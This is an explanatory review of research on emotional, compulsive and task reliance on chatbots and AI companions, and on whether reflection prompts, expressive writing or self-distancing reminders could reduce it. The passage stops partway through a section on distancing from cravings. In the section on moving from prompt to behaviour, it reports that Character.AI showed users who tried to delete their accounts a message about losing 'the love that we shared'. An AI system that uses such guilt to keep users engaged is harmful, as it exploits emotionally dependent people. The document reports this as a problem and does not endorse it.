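# Can prompts that encourage reflection reduce unhealthy reliance on chatbots?

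## What unhealthy reliance is, and how reflection might reduce it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in everyday language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT for work, study and advice. Some also have an AI companion, a chatbot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, on apps such as Replika and Character.AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, and 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

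Affection for a chatbot can be meaningful and harmless, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, but some people find that they cannot stop using the chatbot, or that it has replaced their friends or their own judgement. One proposed remedy is the reflection prompt, a message or exercise that asks people to examine their own feelings, reasons or use before going on. It may be a single question on the screen or twenty minutes of private writing. Such a prompt could change how people feel, how much they use the chatbot, or how far the chatbot influences what they think and do. It may change one of these without changing the others. For example, someone may feel calmer after a prompt but go on chatting for just as long.

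### Three kinds of reliance and how researchers measure them

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or closeness so much that the user is distressed without it or it displaces other support. An example is a student who tells her AI companion about every quarrel, no longer rings the friend she used to confide in, and panics when the app goes down for an evening.

Compulsive use means using a chatbot or app more than one intends and repeatedly failing to cut down. For example, a man might open a role-play app before bed, intending to use it for ten minutes, and still be using it at three in the morning. He might then delete the app but reinstall it by the weekend.

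Task reliance means using a chatbot for thinking or work that one would be better off doing oneself. For example, a trainee might let a chatbot draft all her emails, then find that she can no longer start one alone.

A person can show all of these at once, and researchers have no settled names for them. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used interchangeably, sometimes without definition. They could still sort most of the work into strands on compulsive use, the delegation of thinking and emotional dependence. Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional reliance" more neutrally, for any turning to an AI for support, and keep "emotional overreliance" for cases that become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They also point out that emotional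 overreliance is harder to judge than overreliance on tasks, where there is a fairly clear test of whether the user accepted a wrong answer, because nobody has an equivalent test for too much comfort.

Most researchers measure reliance by questionnaire. They ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which measures compulsive use, or "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which measures emotional reliance. Both statements come from a scale that Dagnino and colleagues examined. The scale also includes a preference for ChatGPT as a way to find information, which may show only that a person finds it useful. Adding the answers into one score makes it hard to tell apart users who are lonely, users who cannot stop and users who are satisfied. Many scales were adapted from measures of something else, such as social media or smartphone addiction,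 and researchers in one study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Most of the 37 studies also surveyed people only once, and more than half recruited college or university students.

Such scales can miss much of what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, but as a group those 74 did not score as dependent on existing measures. They mostly described constant use and delegation, followed by a sense that their own abilities were fading. On a five-point scale, their median answer was 5 for using chatbots to make life easier and 2 for using them to manage feelings. Many were describing task reliance, while the scales had come largely from clinical work on addiction.

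Usage logs record how often, how long and at what hours a person chats, without relying on memory. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months and separately surveyed more than 4,000 users. It found that very high use went together with more self-reported signs of dependence. But logs don't show why someone was chatting. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* raises this problem with counting frequency alone, since people who use a chatbot similar amounts may be casually enjoying it, seeking a little extra reassurance or relying on it as a central way to cope with distress.

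Transcripts show more about why people use chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues had annotators read 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They found at least one behaviour that pointed to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72), and visible harm to the person or their relationships in 10.5% (about 12). This gap is a reason for caution about any remedy that treats every sign of reliance as a problem, although transcripts also miss harm that users never mention.

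### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations about whatever they liked. They tracked loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

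The assigned styles and topics had no significant effect on any of these, even though the conversations differed from group to group. That means the differences in outcomes between groups were no larger than chance could readily produce. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared consistently worse, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it socially also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

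The trial found no effect, but everyone in the comparison had a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none. Changing the voice or topic is also a fairly mild intervention compared with directly adjusting how strongly a model encourages users to bond with it, as researchers did in a separate steering trial.

The link between heavy use and poor outcomes does not show that one caused the other, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned who got the engaging voice, but not how long each person chatted per day. Suppose a participant goes through a break-up during the month. She becomes lonelier and also talks to the chatbot more, so her data would show heavy use alongside rising loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on her, or helped a little. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove the problem,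 because the break-up came later. Fang herself, in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, was wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

Other evidence suggests that the influence may run both ways. An observational study covered by PsyPost found initial signs that loneliness leads people to use chatbots for company and that this use may, over time, make them lonelier. The researchers urged caution about the result, which relied on self-reports. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

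If heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, a reflection prompt that shortens their chats should help them. But if loneliness drives the use, the same prompt may reduce their hours while leaving them just as lonely and taking away a source of comfort.

### Types of overuse, and the dispute over "addiction"

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. They chose accounts in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and sorted those that were clear enough into types.

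The largest group, with 125 entries, was "escapist roleplay", in which people became so absorbed in fictional worlds and characters they built with the chatbot that they neglected school, work or sleep. Another 86 entries described a "pseudosocial companion", a chatbot that the user treated as a friend or lover. Only 13 described an "epistemic rabbit hole", a run of questions and answers that the user could not stop. In the researchers' view, the three groups have in common that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, as if from a genie.

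These types don't match the kinds of reliance above one to one. The companion type combines emotional reliance with compulsive use. Escapist roleplay is compulsive use, but the story often draws people more than any bond with the chatbot does. The rabbit hole is only partly task reliance, since a person may have no task and simply be unable to stop asking questions. A prompt about loneliness would fit many companion users but might mean little to someone absorbed in a roleplay.

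Shen and colleagues use the word addiction deliberately. They coded the posts against established components of behavioural addiction, which is addiction to an activity rather than a substance. Of the 197 entries that mentioned any symptom, 109 described preoccupation with the chatbot, 63 described conflict with other parts of life, 45 a failure to cut down and 38 distress when the person could not chat. Their senior author, Dongwook Yoon, complains in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that some researchers deny the problem is real, although the article also notes that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. The posts are good evidence that some people suffer and lose control, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the team searched for people who already used words like "addiction" and "hooked". Coding accounts with a checklist from addiction research will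 also tend to find addiction symptoms in them. Dagnino and colleagues make a similar complaint about questionnaires, most of which assume that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming problems.

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues took the opposite view in a 2026 critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*. In psychology, attachment means that a person wants to stay near another, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they part. Addiction requires loss of control, the crowding out of other priorities, or persistence despite real harm. The reviewers found that the studies did not establish either. They concluded that people do form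 meaningful connections with these systems, with widely varying degrees of involvement.

The review does not claim to be exhaustive, the records of its original search have been lost, and it covers work only up to 2025, so it omits the published Reddit study. Psychiatric opinion is divided. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework, partly because of rare cases in which vulnerable users developed psychotic symptoms. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal but acknowledges that it may not be clinically diagnosable. By contrast, *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) reports a warning that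 using "addiction" loosely could trivialise the clinical condition.

The two camps disagree more about what it takes to establish a disorder than about what users experience. "Compulsive use" is the safer term because it describes the behaviour without diagnosing it. The dispute still matters in practice, because a reflection prompt leaves the decision with the user and so relies on them having some control over the habit. The closer someone is to addiction in the strict sense, the less we should expect a prompt to help.

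### From prompt to changed behaviour

The case for reflection prompts assumes that a person notices the prompt, gains some distance from the urge to chat, forms an intention, acts on it, and keeps doing so. This way of reasoning about prompts is untested, but it helps identify where a given prompt could fail. The student with the AI companion, for example, might open the app at midnight and see the question "What are you hoping to get from this chat?"

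A user may not take in a prompt to reflect. People dismiss pop-ups by reflex, and someone who opens an app out of habit is already paying little attention. A prompt that arrives when the user is deep in conversation has to compete with the chat for their attention.

If she does read it, the question is supposed to help her pause and examine her wish to chat before acting on it. But a question about her feelings may instead lead her to ruminate, going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly without resolving them, and then want the companion more than before.

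Once she has some distance, she still has to decide what to do. She may think "I should use this less" without deciding what to do tonight. She may also conclude that she wants twenty minutes of company. That could be a sound judgement, but a researcher who counts minutes of use would record it as a failure of the prompt.

Many of the Reddit users struggled to act on the intention. One had deleted their ChatGPT account repeatedly and still could not stop. Another reinstalled the app every time they removed it. A third knew that the companion was not real and sometimes cried over the hours spent on it, but carried on because it felt good. All three already had insight into their use. Companies can also make this step harder. On Character.AI, a user who tried to delete an account saw a message about losing "the love that we shared".

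Suppose a reflection prompt leads a user to close the app tonight. Tomorrow she will still have an unresolved quarrel with her sister and a friend she hasn't called. By the tenth evening, she may be dismissing the prompt without reading it. She may also switch to a chatbot that has no prompt, and her reduced use of the first app would then look like a success in its log even though she still relies on a chatbot.

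The Reddit accounts suggest that the heaviest users already know they have a problem and get stuck at a later step, so a prompt would mostly tell them what they know. Those who just tried to stop were split on whether it had helped. But people who post about their addiction have already noticed it. The sample leaves out people who haven't noticed their use increasing, and they may benefit more from a well-timed question.

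If, hypothetically, 70% of people completed each of the five steps, of those who reach it, only about 17% would complete them all (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). So a prompt that most people read and like can still do little to average use. Results may also differ by outcome, because a person's mood could improve as soon as she gains distance, whereas her hours of use cannot fall until she acts.

Reducing task reliance requires less of the user. A trainee who sees "What would you answer yourself?" only has to think briefly about the problem in front of her, and she can try again on the next one. She does not have to give up something she craves. On this reasoning, prompts are more likely to change how people treat a chatbot's answers than to weaken a compulsive habit.

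Designers can also reduce use without encouraging reflection by adding friction, which is a delay, extra step or limit meant to slow an action down. A person who gives up during a ten-second wait may not have reflected at all. When a prompt comes with a delay, researchers need to compare it with the delay alone to find out what the reflection contributed.

### How trials express their results

Trials of prompts usually report their results in one of two units. For outcomes that come in degrees, such as minutes of use or a loneliness score, researchers often give an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Suppose people who see a prompt chat for an average of 50 minutes a day, those who don't average 60, and individuals typically differ from their group's average by about 20 minutes. Then d is 10 divided by 20, or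 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If use follows a bell curve, about 31% of the people without the prompt would still chat less than the average person who had it.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone opened the app after midnight, researchers often use the odds ratio (OR), which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose 30 of 100 people with a prompt open the app, compared with 50 of 100 without it. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43, in the prompt group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the other, so the odds ratio is about 0.43. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the odds are 57% lower with the prompt, but the number of people opening the app is only 40% lower (30 instead of 50). The gap between these two percentages grows as the outcome becomes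 more common.

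## Writing about feelings in private

Since the 1980s, psychologists have been testing a form of reflection called expressive writing, in which a person writes privately about upsetting experiences and feelings, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on several days. This is far more demanding than answering a question on a screen, so the trials give some idea of what private reflection can achieve when people put effort into it. Nearly all of the trials measured how people felt afterwards, but very few measured whether people changed a habit.

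### The procedure

*Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (Baikie and Wilhelm, 2005) describes the first experiment on expressive writing, by the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleague Sandra Beall. College students wrote for 15 minutes on four consecutive days about the most upsetting experiences of their lives, while a comparison group wrote about trivial subjects such as their room or their shoes. Over the next four months, the first group visited the health centre less often.

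Later researchers mostly kept to this design. Participants write alone, usually for 20 minutes. Researchers ask them to explore their deepest thoughts and feelings about an important emotional issue, which they may connect to their relationships, their past or the person they want to become. They can ignore spelling and grammar but must keep writing until the time is up. They repeat this on two to four more days, on the same subject or a new one, and nobody comments on what they write. People in the comparison group write for just as long about something neutral, such as their plans for the day, and leave out their feelings. Since both groups spend the same time writing, any difference between them should come from what they write about.

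People usually feel worse straight after writing about something painful. Baikie and Wilhelm consider this distress short-lived and mostly harmless, although they also cite studies in which survivors of childhood abuse and a small group of traumatised veterans did worse than their comparison groups. They advise clinicians to give patients ten minutes afterwards to compose themselves. A chatbot user who answers a searching question at midnight may have no such help, and if she feels worse, she can easily go back to her AI companion.

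### Why writing might help

Most of the evidence is against the idea that writing helps people by letting them release their feelings. Writing about emotions alone helped less than writing about both the event and the emotions, and people who expressed more distress did not benefit more. Pennebaker proposed instead that holding back painful thoughts strains the body, and that writing relieves this strain. But that can't fully explain the benefit, because in one experiment, people who wrote about traumas they had only imagined also became healthier, and they could not have been holding those back.

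Writing may also help people turn scattered memories into a coherent account. Pennebaker used software to count different kinds of words and found that people whose health improved used more words like "because" and "realise" as the sessions went on. A coherent account can lead to reappraisal, a change in what an event means to the person. For example, a student might first write that her friend dropped her, and by the third day write that both of them stopped ringing once exams began.

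Baikie and Wilhelm consider this explanation likely, but Stapleton, Zhang and Berman (2021), in *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, place it among the least supported. Stapleton and colleagues see more evidence that repeatedly facing a memory dulls the reaction to it, and that writers gain a sense of control over their emotions. The word counts can't show whether the explanation is right, because people who are already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened.

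In *Stepping back to move forward*, Park, Ayduk and Kross tested whether writing promotes self-distancing, or looking at one's own experience as an outside observer would. In two experiments, people wrote for 15 minutes on three consecutive days about either a distressing experience or something unemotional. In the second experiment, another group only thought about their distressing experience for the same amount of time. One day after the final session, the people who had written about a distressing experience took a more distanced view of it than any other group. Those who had gained more distance reacted less emotionally to the experience a month later and, in the second experiment, also six months later.

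Comparison with the group that only thought about their experience suggests that writing has an effect beyond that of thinking alone. It is less certain that gaining distance from the experience made people calmer. Park and colleagues randomly assigned people to write but could not randomly assign how much distance each person gained, so some other effect of writing may have produced both the distance and the calm.

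The benefits may also be limited to the subject of the writing. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 120 students who had each been through at least two difficult events. Most wrote for 20 minutes in total about one of these events, and the rest wrote about something interesting that had happened to them. The first group felt stronger and less upset about the event they wrote about than about the other one, and were less inclined to avoid thinking about it. But they had unwanted thoughts about it no less often. If the same holds for chatbot users, a student who writes about a quarrel with her sister may feel better about the quarrel but still take her other problems to her AI companion.

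### Effects on depression and distress

Several meta-analyses have combined results from many trials into one estimate, and the later ones found smaller effects than the first. *Written emotional expression* (Smyth, 1998) combined 13 studies of healthy people and found an overall effect size of about 0.47, which is close to medium. *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) combined 146 studies and found an effect size of 0.15. Both figures include physical and psychological outcomes.

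*Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) looked only at depression, pooling 39 randomised trials with 4,009 participants. It excluded trials that had recruited people for a physical illness or a history of trauma. Immediately after the last session, symptoms had fallen slightly more among the expressive writers than in the comparison groups, with an effect size of 0.09. At the first follow-up, on average about six months later, the difference was 0.03, which was too small to distinguish from zero because the data were compatible with anything from a benefit of 0.16 to a harm of 0.09.

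In about 40% of the writing groups with known starting scores, the average starting score was above the threshold for mild depression, and trials with more depressed participants did not find larger benefits. It therefore seems unlikely that the participants simply had too few symptoms to improve.

A later meta-analysis of 31 trials with 4,012 people, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, was a little more favourable. It found a small but statistically significant benefit across depression, anxiety and stress (effect size 0.12), which appeared only after a delay. With a difference of that size, about 55% of the comparison group would have more symptoms than the average writer, compared with 50% if writing had no effect. By contrast, *The durability of beneficial health effects associated with expressive writing* (2009), a trial with 68 first-year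 students, found that the writers were less depressed at two months but not at later follow-ups. A few sessions of private writing probably do little for the average healthy adult's mood, though some individuals may gain more.

More sessions seem to help somewhat. Reinhold and colleagues estimated that each additional session increased the effect by 0.03 and that a specific topic, such as a recent divorce, increased it by about 0.1. If that pattern held, the effect of ten sessions on a specific topic would be about 0.28 larger than that of four sessions on an open one. However, most of the trials used only three or four sessions, so this figure goes well beyond the evidence. Trials with more sessions may also have differed in other ways.

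The evidence on topics is less consistent. Frattaroli also found larger effects with more sessions but no clear advantage for specific topics. Baikie and Wilhelm suggest that assigned topics may partly explain why some studies found no benefit, because many of those studies told people to write about the event they were recruited for instead of letting them choose. So it remains unclear whether a writing exercise for chatbot users should ask about the chatbot or about whatever is troubling them.

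Writing guided by a therapist has had much larger effects. Reinhold and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine studies in which trained therapists led the writing for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, with an effect size of 0.81. These patients had a different condition and much more help, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could achieve by writing alone.

### Writing after a marital separation

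Someone who gives up an AI companion may lose what feels like a confidant or a partner. The closest parallel among the writing trials is *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation*, in which Sbarra, Boals and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 90 recently separated adults to three kinds of writing. One group did ordinary expressive writing. Another wrote about their feelings as a story of the marriage, with a beginning, a middle and an end. The comparison group listed their daily activities without emotions or opinions. The participants had separated about three months earlier on average, and they wrote for 20 minutes on three consecutive days, according to *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds* (Blue, 2012).

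Sbarra expected the story version to work best. About eight months later, however, people who were prone to rumination and still searching for the meaning of their separation had significantly worse emotional outcomes if they had done either kind of expressive writing than if they had listed their activities. Among people who ruminated little, the type of writing made no real difference.

Sbarra suggests that these people were already going over the separation repeatedly, and the instructions made them do it once more in greater depth. Writing about daily activities may have turned their attention to organising their lives. Herbert, in *It was a dark and stormy divorce*, suggests that thinking about lunch and laundry may have distracted them from brooding. The way people write could matter too. Giovanetti and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which people who wrote from inside their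 own experience ruminated more and felt worse than people who wrote from a distance.

Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues (2017), in *Tell me a story*, call the result iatrogenic, meaning that the treatment itself did harm. The study's design doesn't support a claim that strong. Every participant wrote something, so expressive writing may have done nothing while writing about daily life helped. The sample was also small, with about 30 people in each group, only some of whom were ruminators, and other researchers would need to replicate the unexpected finding.

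However, *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* (Yang and Li, 2020) cites an earlier study in which three 20-minute writing sessions reduced depression for up to six months, and people who brooded more ended up less depressed than those who brooded less. Timing may explain the conflict. Three months after a separation, a person may still be dealing with lawyers, money and an empty house, and may not yet have a finished story to tell.

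More guidance might also keep ruminators from repeating the same thoughts. Yang and Li gave ten students prone to negative rumination five weekly sessions in which they wrote about how they had coped with bad events, what good had come of them, and happy events. Their depression fell and their satisfaction with life rose, while nine students on a waiting list did not change. The trial was tiny, and the writing group also had homework and a counsellor's feedback, so the writing may not have caused the improvement.

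For AI companions, the separation trial is mainly a reason to be careful about whom to prompt. An open-ended question about feelings is probably a poor choice for someone who already lies awake wondering whether her companion really cared about her. The comparison is limited because, unlike a separated spouse, a companion user can resume the relationship by reinstalling an app. Sbarra and colleagues also studied how distressed people were, not how often they contacted their former partners.

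### A peer, a chatbot or a one-sentence journal

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial, published in 2026, in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team had designed to act as an ideal supportive friend by listening, validating their feelings and checking in on them. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

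Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students felt less negative after chatting with it than after journaling. A chatbot can therefore make an isolated user feel better each evening without making her less lonely, and she may keep returning for that relief.

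Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. A student who texts a classmate also gains an acquaintance on campus, which could reduce loneliness without any exchange of support.

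The trial doesn't show that writing fails, because it wasn't designed to test writing. Li (2025) calls the journal the control condition in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the thesis version of the study. It was meant to give the third group a small daily task, and writing one sentence a day is very different from writing for twenty minutes about one's deepest feelings. The researchers also chose first-year students because they were at risk of loneliness, not because they relied on chatbots. Even so, the students who kept a journal were the least likely to continue once the study ended, and those with a human partner were the most likely. Even if an exercise works while people keep it up, it can't do much about a habit that lasts for months if they drop it within weeks.

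### Writing to change a habit

The evidence that expressive writing changes behaviour is weak. Smyth found that it improved several health outcomes but not health behaviours. Baikie and Wilhelm similarly report that it generally does not affect exercise, diet or the use of alcohol and drugs. This is not very surprising, since the standard instructions don't mention habits, and a person can come to understand her parents' divorce much better without considering how much she drinks.

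The closest test of expressive writing against a compulsive behaviour involved video games. National University of Singapore's *Effects of Temporary Abstinence and Expressive Writing on Gaming* is the registry entry for a completed trial with 321 regular players aged 18 to 35. All had some problems with gaming and used it for emotional comfort, which makes them rather like people who rely on AI companions. One group stopped gaming for a week and wrote expressively for 15 minutes on four days. The comparison group played as usual and did neutral writing on the same schedule. The researchers measured problematic gaming and gaming time, with a follow-up after one month, but the entry gives no results.

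Even a clear success in the Singapore study would not show that the writing worked, because only the group that wrote about their feelings also stopped playing. In *Effectiveness of Brief Abstinence for Modifying Problematic Internet Gaming Cognitions and Behaviors*, a pilot study, 24 adults gave up online games for 84 hours with no writing exercise and afterwards played for fewer hours. The break alone could therefore account for any improvement in Singapore. To find out what writing adds, researchers would need to give both groups the same break but assign expressive writing to only one.

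## Self-distancing and reminders to drink less

Expressive writing takes an hour or more in total, and there is little sign that it changes habits. Self-distancing takes only a minute or two and people can do it anywhere, so a short phone reminder can prompt it. Researchers have tested whether such reminders change how often students drink.

### The theory and its techniques

In *Making Meaning out of Negative Experiences by Self-Distancing*, the psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk try to explain why thinking about a bad experience sometimes helps but often leads people to ruminate and feel worse. They argue that the result depends on the person's viewpoint. A self-immersed person relives the event through her own eyes and feels the original hurt again. Self-distancing, or stepping back from that viewpoint, should keep her calm enough to reinterpret what happened.

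Suppose that a student called Anna has quarrelled with her sister and wants to tell her AI companion about it. If she is immersed in the quarrel, she replays it and thinks, "Why am I so angry?" She could gain distance in several ways:

- **Observer's view:** She pictures the kitchen as a fly on the wall would see it, with two sisters arguing and one of them reaching for her phone.
- **Own name or third person:** She asks herself, "Why is Anna so angry?" *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes* describes the same switch, from "I" to "he" or "she".
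- **Looking back from the future:** She imagines her life in ten years, as the instructions in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* asked people to do, and considers the quarrel from there.

*Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* (Cova, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the theory. In experiments, people who reflected from a distance were less upset, both immediately and later, and ruminated less than people who stayed immersed. Studies of people with major depression had similar results. Kross and Ayduk attribute the benefit to thinking the experience through from a distance. Distance alone can become a chronic way of avoiding the problem.

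Cova and colleagues also describe a theory by the psychologist Edward Watkins that conflicts with this one on what people should ask themselves. Watkins holds that asking "why" about a bad experience leads to sweeping, self-critical answers, and that people do better to ask how it happened, step by step. Kross and Ayduk think that "why" questions help as long as the person asks them from a distance. Experiments support both views, but Cova and colleagues found that neither side had directly compared its proposals with the other's. Someone designing a prompt for Anna therefore has no firm basis for choosing between "Why do you want to chat?" and "What happened just before you picked up your phone?"

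### Two field studies of student drinkers

Jovanova, Cosme and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological distance intervention reminders reduce alcohol consumption frequency in daily life*, tested whether distancing could reduce everyday drinking in two studies of American college students who were not dependent on alcohol. The campus study, done before the COVID-19 pandemic, had 108 participants, and the pandemic study, done entirely online, had 218.

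The researchers randomly assigned the students to learn one of two distancing techniques or to join a control group. One technique was mindfulness, which here meant noticing and accepting thoughts about alcohol without reacting to them automatically. The other was perspective-taking, in which students imagined how a particular friend who drank less than they did would respond.

After a short training session, every student received two text messages a day for 28 days, at 2 pm and 9 pm. They also answered two surveys a day about whether they had drunk any alcohol since the last survey. *Predicting individual differences in digital alcohol intervention effectiveness through multimodal data* (Fuchs, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of the messages. The mindfulness message told students who were around alcohol that day to "notice, acknowledge, and accept the thoughts and feelings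 you have". The other message named the friend and asked students to imagine how that friend would react.

Students in the distancing groups alternated weekly between these reminders and control messages. The control messages encouraged them to respond to alcohol naturally. Some students started with the reminders and others with the control messages. The control group received control messages for all four weeks.

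Students in both distancing groups reported drinking less often in active weeks:

| Share of surveys reporting a drink | Active weeks | Inactive weeks | Control group, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus study, mindfulness | 12.6% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Campus study, perspective-taking | 12.9% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Pandemic study, mindfulness | 9.1% | 12.1% | 9.9% |
| Pandemic study, perspective-taking | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9.9% |

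The odds that participants reported no drinking in a survey were 34% higher in active weeks in the campus study and 39% higher in the pandemic study. Only the pandemic result remained statistically significant after Jovanova and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The reduction was small in absolute terms. Two active weeks contained 28 surveys, so a fall of two or three percentage points amounts to less than one drinking occasion per fortnight. Jovanova and colleagues say that drinking in the campus study fell from one occasion every six days to one every eight, but this appears to count each survey as a full day. With two surveys a day, the intervals would be about three and four days.

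The reminders had no detectable effect on how much students drank once they started. This may be because the messages did not explicitly ask them to drink less on each occasion. Or a text at 9 pm may influence whether someone has a first drink but have little effect by the third.

Fuchs and colleagues reanalysed data from 181 students in the distancing groups and found that only 22% in the campus study and 12% in the pandemic study had cut their drinking by more than one occasion between inactive and active weeks. The best predictor of this reduction was how students perceived the heaviest drinkers in their social group. The reminders worked best for students who thought these friends drank regularly but moderately, at about two and a half drinks once or twice a week. The friends' own reports of their drinking did not predict whether students cut down.

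### What alternating weeks can and cannot show

The on-off design compares each student with herself, so differences between students, such as how heavily they usually drink, cannot produce the result. Students also received the same number of messages and surveys every week, so extra attention cannot explain it either. Because the order of the weeks varied, a general decline in drinking over the month would not favour the active weeks.

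Jovanova and colleagues also found that the fall was larger in the distancing groups than in the control group, with r = 0.19 in the campus study and r = 0.24 in the pandemic study. By convention, an r of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is a medium one.

The comparison with the control group adds little to the finding that students in the distancing groups drank less often in active weeks than in inactive ones. The control group had no active weeks, so the researchers randomly labelled two of its four weeks as "active", repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. This averaging should bring each control student's change close to zero, regardless of their drinking.

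The design cannot establish that the reminders reduced drinking over the whole month. In the pandemic study, the distancing groups drank about as often in active weeks as the control group did throughout, and more often in inactive weeks. Students might have put off some drinks until the following week, or taken the message to respond naturally as permission to drink. The distancing groups might also have contained people who already drank more, which the study could not rule out because it did not record how much anyone drank beforehand. Jovanova and colleagues found no overall difference between the groups in how often they drank, and they advise caution about comparing the groups.

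Bolzenkötter, Neubauer and Koval (2025), in *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention*, point out that, in general, an effect within individuals may not appear as an equal difference between groups. For example, Anna might skip her companion chatbot on an evening with a reminder, then chat for twice as long as usual the next evening. Comparing the two evenings would make the reminder look very effective, even though her total use had not changed.

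It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since the studies followed students for no more than 28 days. Jovanova and colleagues take the return to more frequent drinking in inactive weeks as a sign that people need repeated reminders. That is plausible, but the control messages may also have contributed, because they told students to respond naturally just after a week of practising a different response. The studies also relied on students' own reports, and students who had learned a technique for dealing with alcohol could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

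### Distance without reinterpretation

The drinking studies measured behaviour but did not test whether distancing caused the change. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, Lau and Tov (2023) examined what people think about when they follow distancing instructions. They asked 462 university students in Singapore to recall something upsetting from the past four weeks. Half relived it through their own eyes and wrote about it as "I", while the other half watched it from outside and wrote in the third person. Within each half, some students only reflected on the event, while others also tried to find something good in it. The main analysis covered 380 students, excluding those who spent an unusually short or long time on the tasks.

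The distancing instructions made students feel further away from the event (effect size 0.50). But these students recounted what happened slightly more than the immersed students did and reinterpreted it no more, whereas the theory predicts less recounting and more reinterpretation. Their emotional reactions were also just as strong. The instruction to look for something good increased reinterpretation (effect size 0.74) and left students in a better mood, whichever viewpoint they had taken.

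One reason may be that the distancing instructions asked students to replay the event as it unfolded, which encourages people to recount it whichever viewpoint they take. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Kross and Ayduk, whose theory other experiments support, but it shows that people can feel distant from an event without thinking about it differently. If Anna's prompt tells her only to picture herself from across the room, she may watch the same quarrel again from a new angle. A prompt that also asks what she could learn from it, or what she would advise a friend to do, seems more likely to change her mind.

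The effect of distancing also depended on how strong the original feeling was. Distancing made the most intense events seem more meaningful and the mildest ones less so. These effects appeared only near the extremes, which would be roughly the top tenth and the bottom eighth of events if intensity followed a bell curve. Distancing may therefore suit Anna better on the evening of a bad quarrel than on a night when she is just bored.

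### Distance from a craving or a passing thought

People can also distance themselves from the thing they want. In *A dismantling study on imaginal retraining in smokers*, Moritz, Gehlenborg and colleagues (2021) showed smokers a picture of a lit cigarette and asked some of them to imagine throwing the cigarette away and watching it shrink. Unlike self-distancing, this exercise moves the object away without changing how the person views herself.

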